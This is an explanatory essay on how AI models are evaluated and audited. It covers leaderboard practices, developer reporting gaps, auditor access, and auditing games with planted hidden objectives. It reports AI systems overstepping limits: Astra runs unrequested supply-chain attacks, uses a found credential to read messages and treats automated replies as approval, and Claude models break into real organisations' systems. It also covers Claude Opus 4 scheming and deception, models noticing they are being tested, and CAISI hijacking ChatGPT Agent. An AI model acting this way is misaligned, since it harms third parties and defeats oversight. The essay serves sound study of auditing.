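Arena denied giving large companies special treatment. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It also said the paper was wrong to put open models' share of the data at 8.8%, and that the correct figure was 40.9%. That disagreement is mostly about definitions. The paper counted "fully open-source" models separately from open-weight ones, and its figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%.

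Arena, then called LMArena, published new rules in September 2025. If a model was tested anonymously before release, its score is now marked "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive (LMArena, 2025). The site also promised a public list of the models it had retired. Singh and colleagues had found that it had quietly stopped showing 205 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. In November 2025, the site began publishing the best and worst rank that each model could plausibly have.

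Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows that by April 2026, a developer that wanted a score listed before a model's general release had to confirm in writing that the public would get the same model. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the score. This rule addresses the kind of confusion that Llama 4 caused.

Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit how many variants a company could test at once, perhaps to three. It has done neither. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants, get the results privately and withdraw a variant before the test is finished. But they cannot stop a test of a model that is already public. Arena also has a commercial reason to keep developers happy, because in September 2025 it began selling evaluations to the companies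 it ranks.

### Two scores for o3

A developer can also choose which test conditions to publicise. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a score for its o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research institute that built FrontierMath, published its own result in April 2025, after the model's release. The two tests differed in several ways.

| | OpenAI's test | Epoch AI's test |
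|---|---|---|
| Model | A pre-release version of o3 | The version released to the public |
| Computing power | "Aggressive" settings, possibly with better supporting software | Probably less |
| Problems | Possibly an earlier set of 180 | A later set of 290 |
| Score | Over 25% | About 10% |

GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) quotes Epoch itself suggesting the differences in computing power, software and problems. It also quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, as saying that every released version used less computing power than the one the foundation had tested.

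The scores differed by about 15 percentage points. If the two tests did use 180 and 290 problems, the standard error of that difference would be about 3.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the results cannot show how much of the gap came from the model, the computing power or the problems.

They also don't show that OpenAI's figure was false. Dataconomy (2025) reports that the results OpenAI published in December included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. However, BusinessGhana reports that in the announcement, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, compared the higher figure with scores of under 2% for every other model then available. To judge how far ahead o3 was, a reader would need to know how the other models would have scored with similar computing power.

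OpenAI had funded Epoch's work on FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the benchmark's 300 core problems and has access to them and their solutions, except for a set that Epoch holds back. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had also agreed verbally not to train its models on the material. Epoch could still test any model and publish the result, which is how the released model's lower score became public.

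Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so both o3 scores come from versions with many flawed problems.

### Which subjects get tested

FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena both measure things that developers like to advertise. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers seven subjects that are often less flattering: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. It examines 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release. Third parties alone produced 211 of the later sources, developers alone produced 17, and the other 20 were developers' reports on both their own and other companies'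 models.

The researchers scored the detail each report gave on each subject from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough information to understand the result). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The gap exaggerates the difference in care, because the researchers found the third-party evaluations by searching for these subjects, while many developers' reports were mainly about something else. A badly designed test can also get a 3 if the report describes it fully.

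Developers reported most consistently on sensitive content, which can quickly embarrass a company. Only 8% of their release reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators. The average score for reporting on environmental impact fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. The earlier figure covers only four models, but companies were plainly able to report this impact when they wanted to.

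Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said companies played down bias because of the political climate. Another said they left out environmental figures to avoid looking bad.

Outside researchers covered bias, unequal performance and sensitive content in much more detail, all of which they can study by sending questions to a model. But they can't calculate a model's training emissions without knowing how much computing power the developer used and where its data centres are. They also can't find out from the model who labelled its training data or what those workers earned. Only the developer can report these facts with authority, so more outside testing would not cover these topics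 unless developers also disclosed more.

Outsiders' choices leave gaps too. They mostly test popular American models, then Chinese ones, and test models from elsewhere much less often. The study also left out joint evaluations by groups such as METR and AISI, because those covered other risks, such as biological weapons. The study therefore can't show whether developers neglect the dangers that take up much of their system cards.

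### What evaluation reports leave out

Even when a report covers the right subject, readers need to know how the evaluators reached their result. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard checklist for reporting this. Auditors would state who they are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed their work. They would also justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

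The researchers compared 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, by both developers and outside evaluators, with this checklist.

| Information | Reports that gave it |
|---|---|
| Limitations of the evaluation | 18 of 20 |
| Assumptions, such as who might misuse the model | 12 of 20 |
| Auditors' expertise | 12 of 20 |
| Access, computing power or time available | 7 of 20 |
| Selection of auditors, conflicts of interest or contracts | 3 of 20 |
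| When the findings would be out of date | None |

Counting three reports as covering conflicts and contracts is generous, because they mostly described arrangements with people who had taken the tests for comparison with the model and gave little information about the evaluators. None of the 20 reports discussed its assumptions thoroughly.

Outside evaluators were not reliably more open than developers. The reports by METR, AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, all scored zero for information about selection and payment. Google's paper on its Gemini 1.5 model received the highest overall score. Staufer and colleagues assessed only what the reports disclosed, so a low score means that readers have less information for judging the evaluation, which may still have been good.

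### From threat model to published summary

A developer's framing can affect an evaluation's threat model, definition of harm, test, threshold, comparison and published summary. In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to know whether its chatbot helps people commit fraud.

| Choice | The developer's answer | Another reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | An amateur who asks once | A gang that makes up to ten attempts |
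| Definition | A complete scam message counts as help | Advice on choosing victims also counts |
| Test | 1,000 requests in English | Requests in several languages |
| Threshold | The model may help with up to 5% | It may help with up to 1% |
| Comparison | The previous model, which helped with 8% | A competitor's model, which helps with 1% |
| Published summary | "Harmful answers have halved" | "One request in 25 still works" |

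Suppose the new model helps with 40 of the 1,000 requests, or 4%. Everything the developer publishes is true, and the model passes. But if each attempt by the gang has an independent 4% chance of success, the gang has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.96¹⁰).

Early choices limit what later ones can reveal. If the developer settles the threat model and the definition before hiring an outside firm to run the test, the firm can repeat all 1,000 requests and confirm the 4% without finding out how well the gang would do. A developer can also narrow the questions after something has gone wrong, as OpenAI did when it limited the inquiry into its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

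Developers can reply that somebody has to decide which risks are plausible, and that they are best placed to do so. They can see how people use and try to misuse their models, and they know what went into the training data. An outsider without this knowledge might spend a five-day test on a threat that no criminal would pursue.

This is a good reason to involve developers in choosing the threat model, and Reuel and colleagues' findings support part of it, since developers have information that nobody else does. But people interviewed for the study also described companies avoiding subjects because of politics and reputation, which have nothing to do with how plausible a risk is. Outsiders have relevant knowledge too. A fraud investigator may understand criminal gangs better than an AI company does, and the doctors in Michigan knew when a sepsis warning would come too late to help.

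A developer could publish the risks it considered and its reasons for rejecting some of them, withholding only the details that would help an attacker. An outside evaluator could then reserve part of its time for risks the developer had rejected or not considered. If the developer was right, the evaluator would lose a few days of testing.

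## How much access auditors need

An outside auditor may have a good question but lack the access needed to answer it. Researchers disagree about how often black-box access is enough. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit needs more. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues compare black-box access to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts, and think it is more than enough in many cases. Other researchers have tried to measure how much access matters by planting faults in models and counting how often auditors find them with each kind of access.

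### The case against black-box testing

An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs a language model accepts. Suppose a model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that starts only when the input contains a particular six-word phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁴ such phrases, and an auditor who tested a million a second would need about 32 billion years to try them all. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box tests can prove that a failure exists but can't rule one out without further assumptions.

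White-box access lets auditors search for failures more efficiently. They can calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to the input would affect the output, and use it to look for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to check whether it still has dangerous abilities despite its safety training.

Inspecting the activations can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. An auditor might suspect that a model adjusts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Sampling conversations might turn up examples, but finding none would be only weak evidence that the model doesn't do this. It would be stronger evidence if nobody could work out a user's politics from the model's activations.

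An auditor who sees only the final output can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. The difference matters if a thief copies the model without the filter.

Casper and colleagues argue separately for outside-the-box access, which includes access to training data and the developer's internal test results. Researchers who inspected widely used training datasets found hateful content and child abuse material that others had overlooked. Auditors who can see a developer's test results can spend their time on what the developer hasn't tested.

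Most of this argument is about which techniques each kind of access makes possible. It doesn't establish how much more an auditor would find in practice. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models, including ones people write by hand, are competitive with white-box attacks.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

In an *auditing game*, researchers give a model a hidden behaviour and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this objective.

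*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model and three found the objective. The team that failed could only query the model from outside, according to Goyal and colleagues, while a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded.

This result fits the case for deeper access, but only one of the four teams was limited to black-box access, and it may have failed because its members were less skilled or unlucky. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, that team would have a 1 in 4 chance of being the one that failed. The comparison also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data, because the successful teams had both.

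Repeating the game with the same people wouldn't help because they now know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could investigate many models from scratch.

### Repeating the game with an AI investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or its fellowship programme, trained 14 hidden behaviours into copies of an open-weight model. The behaviours included subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models.

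The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

The best tools were black-box. They made the model continue raw text, write the user's next message, or continue an answer the investigator had started. In the most successful versions, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the tool.

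| Extra tool | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a chosen opening, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Altering activations to encourage honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

Without the second AI model's help, the three black-box tools did no better than chat. The investigator often used them badly or not at all.

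White-box tools improved audits of some models and worsened audits of others. Five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that Sheshadri and colleagues had taught the behaviour through written descriptions and given the weaker training against confessions. On models with the stronger training against confessions, the tools lowered the rate by almost 4 percentage points.

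Extra access can hurt an audit. An auditor could in principle ignore it, but in practice the investigator had limited time and followed false leads. For example, when it altered a model's activations to encourage honesty, the model often generated admissions of faults it didn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable investigators may use their tools better.

These results don't show that an ordinary user's access is enough. A chat service may not let users choose the opening words of an answer or remove the chat format, so an auditor might still need the developer's permission to use the most successful black-box tools.

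Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested whether white-box tools help more when a model can't be trusted to explain itself. They trained 720 small models to make decisions by hidden rules. For example, a model might agree to break a safety policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models explained their rules truthfully, a third had no training in explaining them, and a third gave false explanations. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and tried to predict the rest.

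When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, tools that used gradients raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, but several other well-known white-box methods gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also prove that a white-box tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information the tool adds about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from the model's answers and explanations. If I is 0.005, the gain can't exceed 5 percentage points. If I is zero, the tool can't help, however much of the model it exposes.

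The value of white-box access can also depend on the fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 models with planted biases about patients. Three white-box methods all helped uncover racial bias, but one of them made age bias harder to find.

### Access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues varied access along with two other resources that an auditor might lack. They measured data by the number of queries the auditor could make or conversations it could study. They measured computing power by the size of the auditor's *probe*, a small neural network that uses information from the audited model to estimate the answer to the audit question.

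The researchers trained each probe on examples with known answers and tested it on new ones. They began with only the model's final output, then added more detailed scores and the activations of its hidden layers, starting with the layer closest to the output. They repeated this with different amounts of data and probe sizes.

The results appear as *level curves*, which work like contour lines on a map. Each curve joins combinations of resources that give equally good audits. If a curve runs from much access and little data to little access and much data, an auditor can make up for missing access with more data. The curves show the best of 64 runs at each point, so a typical run would do worse.

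The fairness task mentioned earlier with New York's hiring audits used 1,650 small models with different gaps between their average predictions for two groups. The auditor could make 4 to 100 queries. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, and more access cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

Data mattered so much because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. Suppose a hiring tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women. An auditor who tests 50 of each will typically misjudge the 10-point gap by about 9 points. With 5,000 of each, the typical error falls to about 0.9 points, without the auditor having to look inside the tool.

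Access mattered much more for detecting manipulated answers, where a dishonest developer responds to the auditor's query with the model's answer to a different query. For example, if the auditor asks about a rejected loan applicant, the developer might return the result for a very similar applicant whom the model accepted. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small models and measured the probe's AUC, which here is the probability that the probe rates a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one.

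Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no decisions got an AUC of about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of how much data or computing power they had. On average, access to the model's raw score added 0.08 to the AUC, the last hidden layer added 0.06 and the first hidden layer added 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and keeps traces of which applicant the model had really assessed. More data helped only up to about 100 queries per model.

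### Unfamiliar kinds of lie

The third task was to detect lies by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were trained on conversations in which the model was instructed either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it could otherwise answer correctly.

Both access and data helped. This table shows the average AUC, with the top-left figure calculated from the reported improvement.

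| Access | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to one hidden layer and 100 conversations did slightly better than one with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers. Each further layer raised the AUC by 0.01 or less on average. With only the text of the replies, the AUC was 0.91 for Google's Gemma but 0.78 for a Mistral model, so a rule based on tests of Gemma could give auditors of the Mistral model too little access.

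The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that weren't in their training. With the most data and full access, the average AUC was 0.99 for familiar lies but 0.67 for new ones. In one new kind, the model changed its usual answer because the question seemed to have a harmful purpose. On these lies, the AUC for two of the models fell to about 0.5, and extra access to hidden layers made detection slightly worse.

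Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie. The probes had no direct access to that instruction, but it may have left traces in the activations. This resembles the label leakage in Epic's sepsis model, which relied partly on signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis. A probe that relies on such traces will fail when a model lies without being told to.

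Training a lie-detecting probe on more data could make it worse at detecting new kinds of lies by fitting it more closely to one kind. In the tests with hidden layers, performance on new lies held steady up to about 560 training conversations and then declined, while performance on familiar lies kept improving. An auditor who tested the probe only on familiar lies would therefore see it improve while it became less useful for detecting others.

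### Faults that nobody planted

Goyal and colleagues could draw level curves only because they knew the right answers. A real auditor doesn't know them and can't be sure that the same trade-offs apply. The models in two of their three tasks were also tiny, with only five inputs each.

Planted faults may differ from those that arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that researchers usually plant them through narrow extra training, and that results can depend heavily on the training method. Sheshadri and colleagues add that such training changes a small, recognisable part of the model, which could make the fault easier to find than one that developed gradually. White-box tools might therefore look more useful in these games than they would be in a real audit.

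All 56 of the models that Sheshadri and colleagues tested had a planted behaviour, and the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, so the results can't show how often an auditor would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, counted false alarms. They built 32 models that predict what will happen to stroke patients and planted a flaw in 24 of them, such as underestimating the risk for one group. An AI auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could see only the models' predictions and was not told about the flaws. It audited each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models.

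But Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, while 15% of all checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. A program written to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24, so finding a known type of flaw may require neither white-box access nor an advanced AI auditor.

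Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships it found in the models without planted flaws, such as a link between two symptoms and a worse outcome. In later patients, 11% of these held true, compared with 6% for pairs chosen at random. Querying a model can reveal what it has learned, but checking whether that is true of patients requires medical records, as it did in Michigan.

None of these experiments tested what an auditor could learn from a company's staff, incident reports or records of its decisions. A planted fault also gives the auditor a fairly clear target, whereas real auditors have to decide which questions are worth asking.

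### Four levels of assurance

Auditors should tell readers how far they can rely on a report's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on the auditor's access, the length of the audit and the amount of checking. Here, "grey-box" access means seeing some of a model's internals.

| Level | Typical access | Reliance on the company's statements | What the auditor could still miss |
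|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited assurance | Black-box access to several versions for a few weeks, and some internal documents | Heavy | Gaps between policy and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2: moderate assurance | Grey-box access for months, with staff interviews and samples of logs | Statements guide the work, but conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
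| AAL-3: high assurance | White-box access for years, and authority to examine any system or decision | Little, because auditors check all important claims | Tampering with the monitoring, or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4: very high assurance | Continuous access, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | None, because auditors assume the company may cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

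At AAL-1, an auditor can see the model's written reasoning and switch off its safety filters. The auditor might report finding no evidence over three weeks that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. OpenAI agreed to only five days for SecureBio's assessment of Astra, which is less than even AAL-1 normally allows.

At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They also examine more than a single product, because a company's public chatbot may be well protected while an internal version with wider permissions is not. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

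They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

The top two levels are hard to reach partly because auditors would have to establish that a company has disclosed all its important systems. Inspecting every model on the company's list can't prove that the list is complete. Auditors would need to account for how the company uses its computing power, since training a large model takes so much of it.

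Suppose a company's chips could provide a million hours of computing in a month, and its records account for 940,000. The auditor needs to know whether the other 60,000 hours were idle time, faults or a secret training run. Even complete records are weak evidence if the company can alter them. AAL-3 therefore requires logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin, and AAL-4 also requires checks on the hardware itself. Brundage and colleagues think the tools could be ready in 2027 if large investments begin soon, but they are unsure.

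AAL-3 and AAL-4 also face organisational obstacles. AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors to work with a company for years without being funded by it. AAL-4 would probably need government involvement, and Brundage and colleagues compare its demands to those of verifying an arms control treaty.

### Protecting secrets during an audit

Developers have reasons to refuse deep access. A competitor could learn from their training methods, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Training data and logs may also contain personal information.

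Black-box access also carries some of these risks. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary queries to extract training data and copy some of a model's abilities. Cen and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries, because an auditor with unlimited queries could in theory reconstruct the model. But a strict limit would most harm audits that depend on large samples, such as tests for unequal treatment.

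Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run white-box tests remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers. To protect private data too, a developer could give auditors a mock model and mock data for building their tests, then run the finished tests on the real model and data.

Remote testing still needs limits on what the auditor gets back. If the auditor knows that an activation is 2 and that its product with a weight is 0.6, they can calculate that the weight is 0.3. With enough such results, someone could reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to be able to object to a particular request and have someone else settle the dispute.

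Auditors can also work at the developer's offices, much as international nuclear inspectors work at the facilities they inspect. Embedded evaluators are beginning to do this in AI. But working on site doesn't guarantee access. Goyal and colleagues point out that the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack worked at OpenAI's offices but couldn't query the main model involved.

Brundage and colleagues suggest several methods from other industries:

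- In company mergers, "clean teams" study confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest.
- An audit firm can divide the work so that no single auditor sees everything.
- Auditors can use monitored devices and sign confidentiality agreements, with penalties for leaks.

One proposal for information that is too sensitive to share at all is to have an AI system analyse it and give the auditor only a summary. The auditor would then need a way to check that the summary was accurate.

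The auditor's tests also need protection, because a developer that sees the questions can train a model to pass them. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, could hide the model from the auditor and the tests from the developer. Anthropic and AISI have tried software for this, but only on small systems that weren't in public use.

Casper and colleagues argue that these measures could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level that developers already accept from their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. The comparison is less convincing where auditors don't face similar legal duties or penalties. Safeguards also can't remove a developer's fear of embarrassing findings. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count it against a company when it refuses access without a good reason, with a fair process for resolving disputes.

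### The least access for each question

Auditors can avoid some of these disputes by requesting only the access they need to answer a question. Cen and colleagues point out, for example, that training data alone can't show whether a hiring tool discriminates, because the same data can produce both fair and unfair models. Disclosing the data would expose the company's information without answering the question, and disclosing the training procedure would expose even more trade secrets without answering it either.

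The experiments support some of the minimums in this table. The others depend mainly on where the relevant evidence is kept.

| Audit question | Least access that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Will the model give dangerous help to an ordinary user? | Black-box access to the version people use |
| Could it give that help if its safeguards failed? | Black-box access to a version without safeguards |
| Does it treat two groups differently on average? | Black-box access, many queries and reliable data on group membership |
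| Do its predictions come true? | The predictions and records of what happened |
| Does it have a hidden tendency? | Sometimes black-box access with control over the prompt format; training data or white-box access if the tendency stays hidden |
| Is the developer passing off answers to other queries as the model's own? | The model's raw scores at least, and preferably its hidden layers |
| Is the model lying? | For familiar lies, the text may be enough for some models, while others need a hidden layer; no level tested is reliable for unfamiliar lies |
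| Did the training data include illegal material? | The training data |
| Did the company follow its own release policy? | Decision records and staff interviews |
| Has the company trained a model in secret? | A full account of its computing power, which auditors can't yet reliably verify |

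## What developers and invited outsiders found in the same models

Researchers who plant faults in a model know how many they planted, but nobody has a complete list of the faults in a commercial model. The closest substitute is to compare what developers and invited outsiders found when they tested the same models in 2025 and 2026.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and related behaviour, partly to catch blind spots in its own assessment. Anthropic chose the subject and the version, and Apollo ran its own tests. Apollo found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing that version. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published this advice in the system card it released with the finished model. The card was Anthropic's first with a detailed assessment of *alignment*,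 meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends.

Anthropic's staff had already seen early versions obey harmful instructions too readily. Anthropic attributed much of what Apollo saw to this fault and expected its later fixes to correct it. Anthropic may be right, but testers who already have one explanation for bad behaviour may stop looking for others, and Apollo did not retest the finished model.

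### Two competitors exchange tests

That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to test each other's models. Each company ran its own in-house tests on the other's models, so neither chose the questions used to test its own. Both published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the work. Anthropic looked for flattery, attempts at self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine safety tests, among other things. It tested models that were already public, with some of the surrounding safeguards switched off.

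No model from either company appeared seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3 did best. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often, sometimes giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

OpenAI probably knew about some of these weaknesses already. By the time the results came out, it had launched GPT-5, which OpenAI (2025) described as substantially less prone to flattery and to making things up. The exchange came too late to affect the release of the models it covered.

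A competitor has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. But the two companies knew they were about to publish reports on each other's models, which gave both a reason to soften their criticism. And if the whole industry has overlooked a risk, both companies' in-house tests are likely to miss it.

### A weakness that OpenAI had missed

The clearest example of outsiders finding something new comes from security testing of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI worked with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on the product in July 2025. OpenAI chose the product and gave CAISI's experts early access so they could learn how it worked. The experts later attacked the released version.

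OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unreported vulnerabilities. At first CAISI thought they were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI's team needed expertise in both conventional security and AI agents to connect the vulnerabilities with the hijacking technique.

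### Opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave AISI and Apollo access to versions of GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. AISI wrote a new test for it, based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software. The model worked on a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block harmful hacking, were off.

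AISI measured how often each model completed a supply-chain attack, which puts harmful code into software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the exercise. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

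Three other tests of the same two models pointed the other way.

| Behaviour | Who designed the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking decoys outside a hacking exercise | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Seriously overstepping in simulated coding work | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Falsifying data in a simulated research task | Apollo | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completing an attack on out-of-scope software | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

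The first and last rows both concern models that go beyond their assigned task, but they rank Astra and Sol in opposite orders. This may be partly because OpenAI used only two decoy services, while AISI simulated a whole internet of possible targets. Skill may also explain part of the difference, since a weaker model could score well because it was unable to complete a long attack, even if it was willing to.

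The attack rate also depended heavily on the instructions. OpenAI's system card, published 25 days before AISI's own account, reports that Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when AISI's instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. AISI later published a rate of 29.2%, and it isn't clear why this is more than twice the earlier 12%. A writer could accurately quote any of these three figures for the same model and the same general kind of attack.

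Astra was more careful than its predecessors in that it often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

AISI's main doubt about its results is that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that they are, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real systems. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described real systems as simulated and then attacked them.

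OpenAI already knew that Astra sometimes overstepped. It had asked Astra and Sol to redo the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it found a secret credential and used it to read messages without asking. AISI found evidence of a more alarming behaviour, a sustained attack on outsiders, which OpenAI had not found in its decoy test.

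OpenAI printed AISI's findings in the system card but left them out of its launch announcement, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket. The announcement did include a favourable comparison between Astra and Sol from OpenAI's own testing.

Apollo had only three days with Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But its reasoning included references to being tested in 41% of samples at one high setting and 51% at the highest. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

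### A release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved it after internal tests. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It fell short on staying within its authorised scope and telling users accurately what work it had done.

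This is strong evidence that developer-run testing can work. OpenAI looked for a problem, found it and gave up a product launch because of it. Apollo could only advise Anthropic not to release a model, and AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra did not stop its release.

The outsiders may still deserve some of the credit. OpenAI had received AISI's results on GPT-6 Astra by early September, and they concerned the same kind of fault. Those results may have influenced what OpenAI tested in the next version, or how strictly it judged its own findings.

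### Breaches in Anthropic's own records

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to check the logs of its own security tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. It described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and urged other developers to do similar reviews.

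An outsider who could only query Claude would not have found these incidents, because the evidence was in Anthropic's logs. But the review missed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another system in January and nobody noticed until August.

CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* describes an incident in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but had access because of a configuration error. Claude accidentally made its target unreachable, then tried eight times to give up, but another error kept the session open. It eventually broke into a third party's system, which it took to be part of the exercise, and read someone's personal information.

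Anthropic had used an AI agent to choose which sessions to examine, and the agent missed some that also had internet access. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened* reports that staff found these sessions while assembling material for METR, which Anthropic had asked to investigate the earlier incidents. Preparing for an outside investigation therefore helped uncover the fourth case before METR had reported anything.

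### When the outside evaluators lost control

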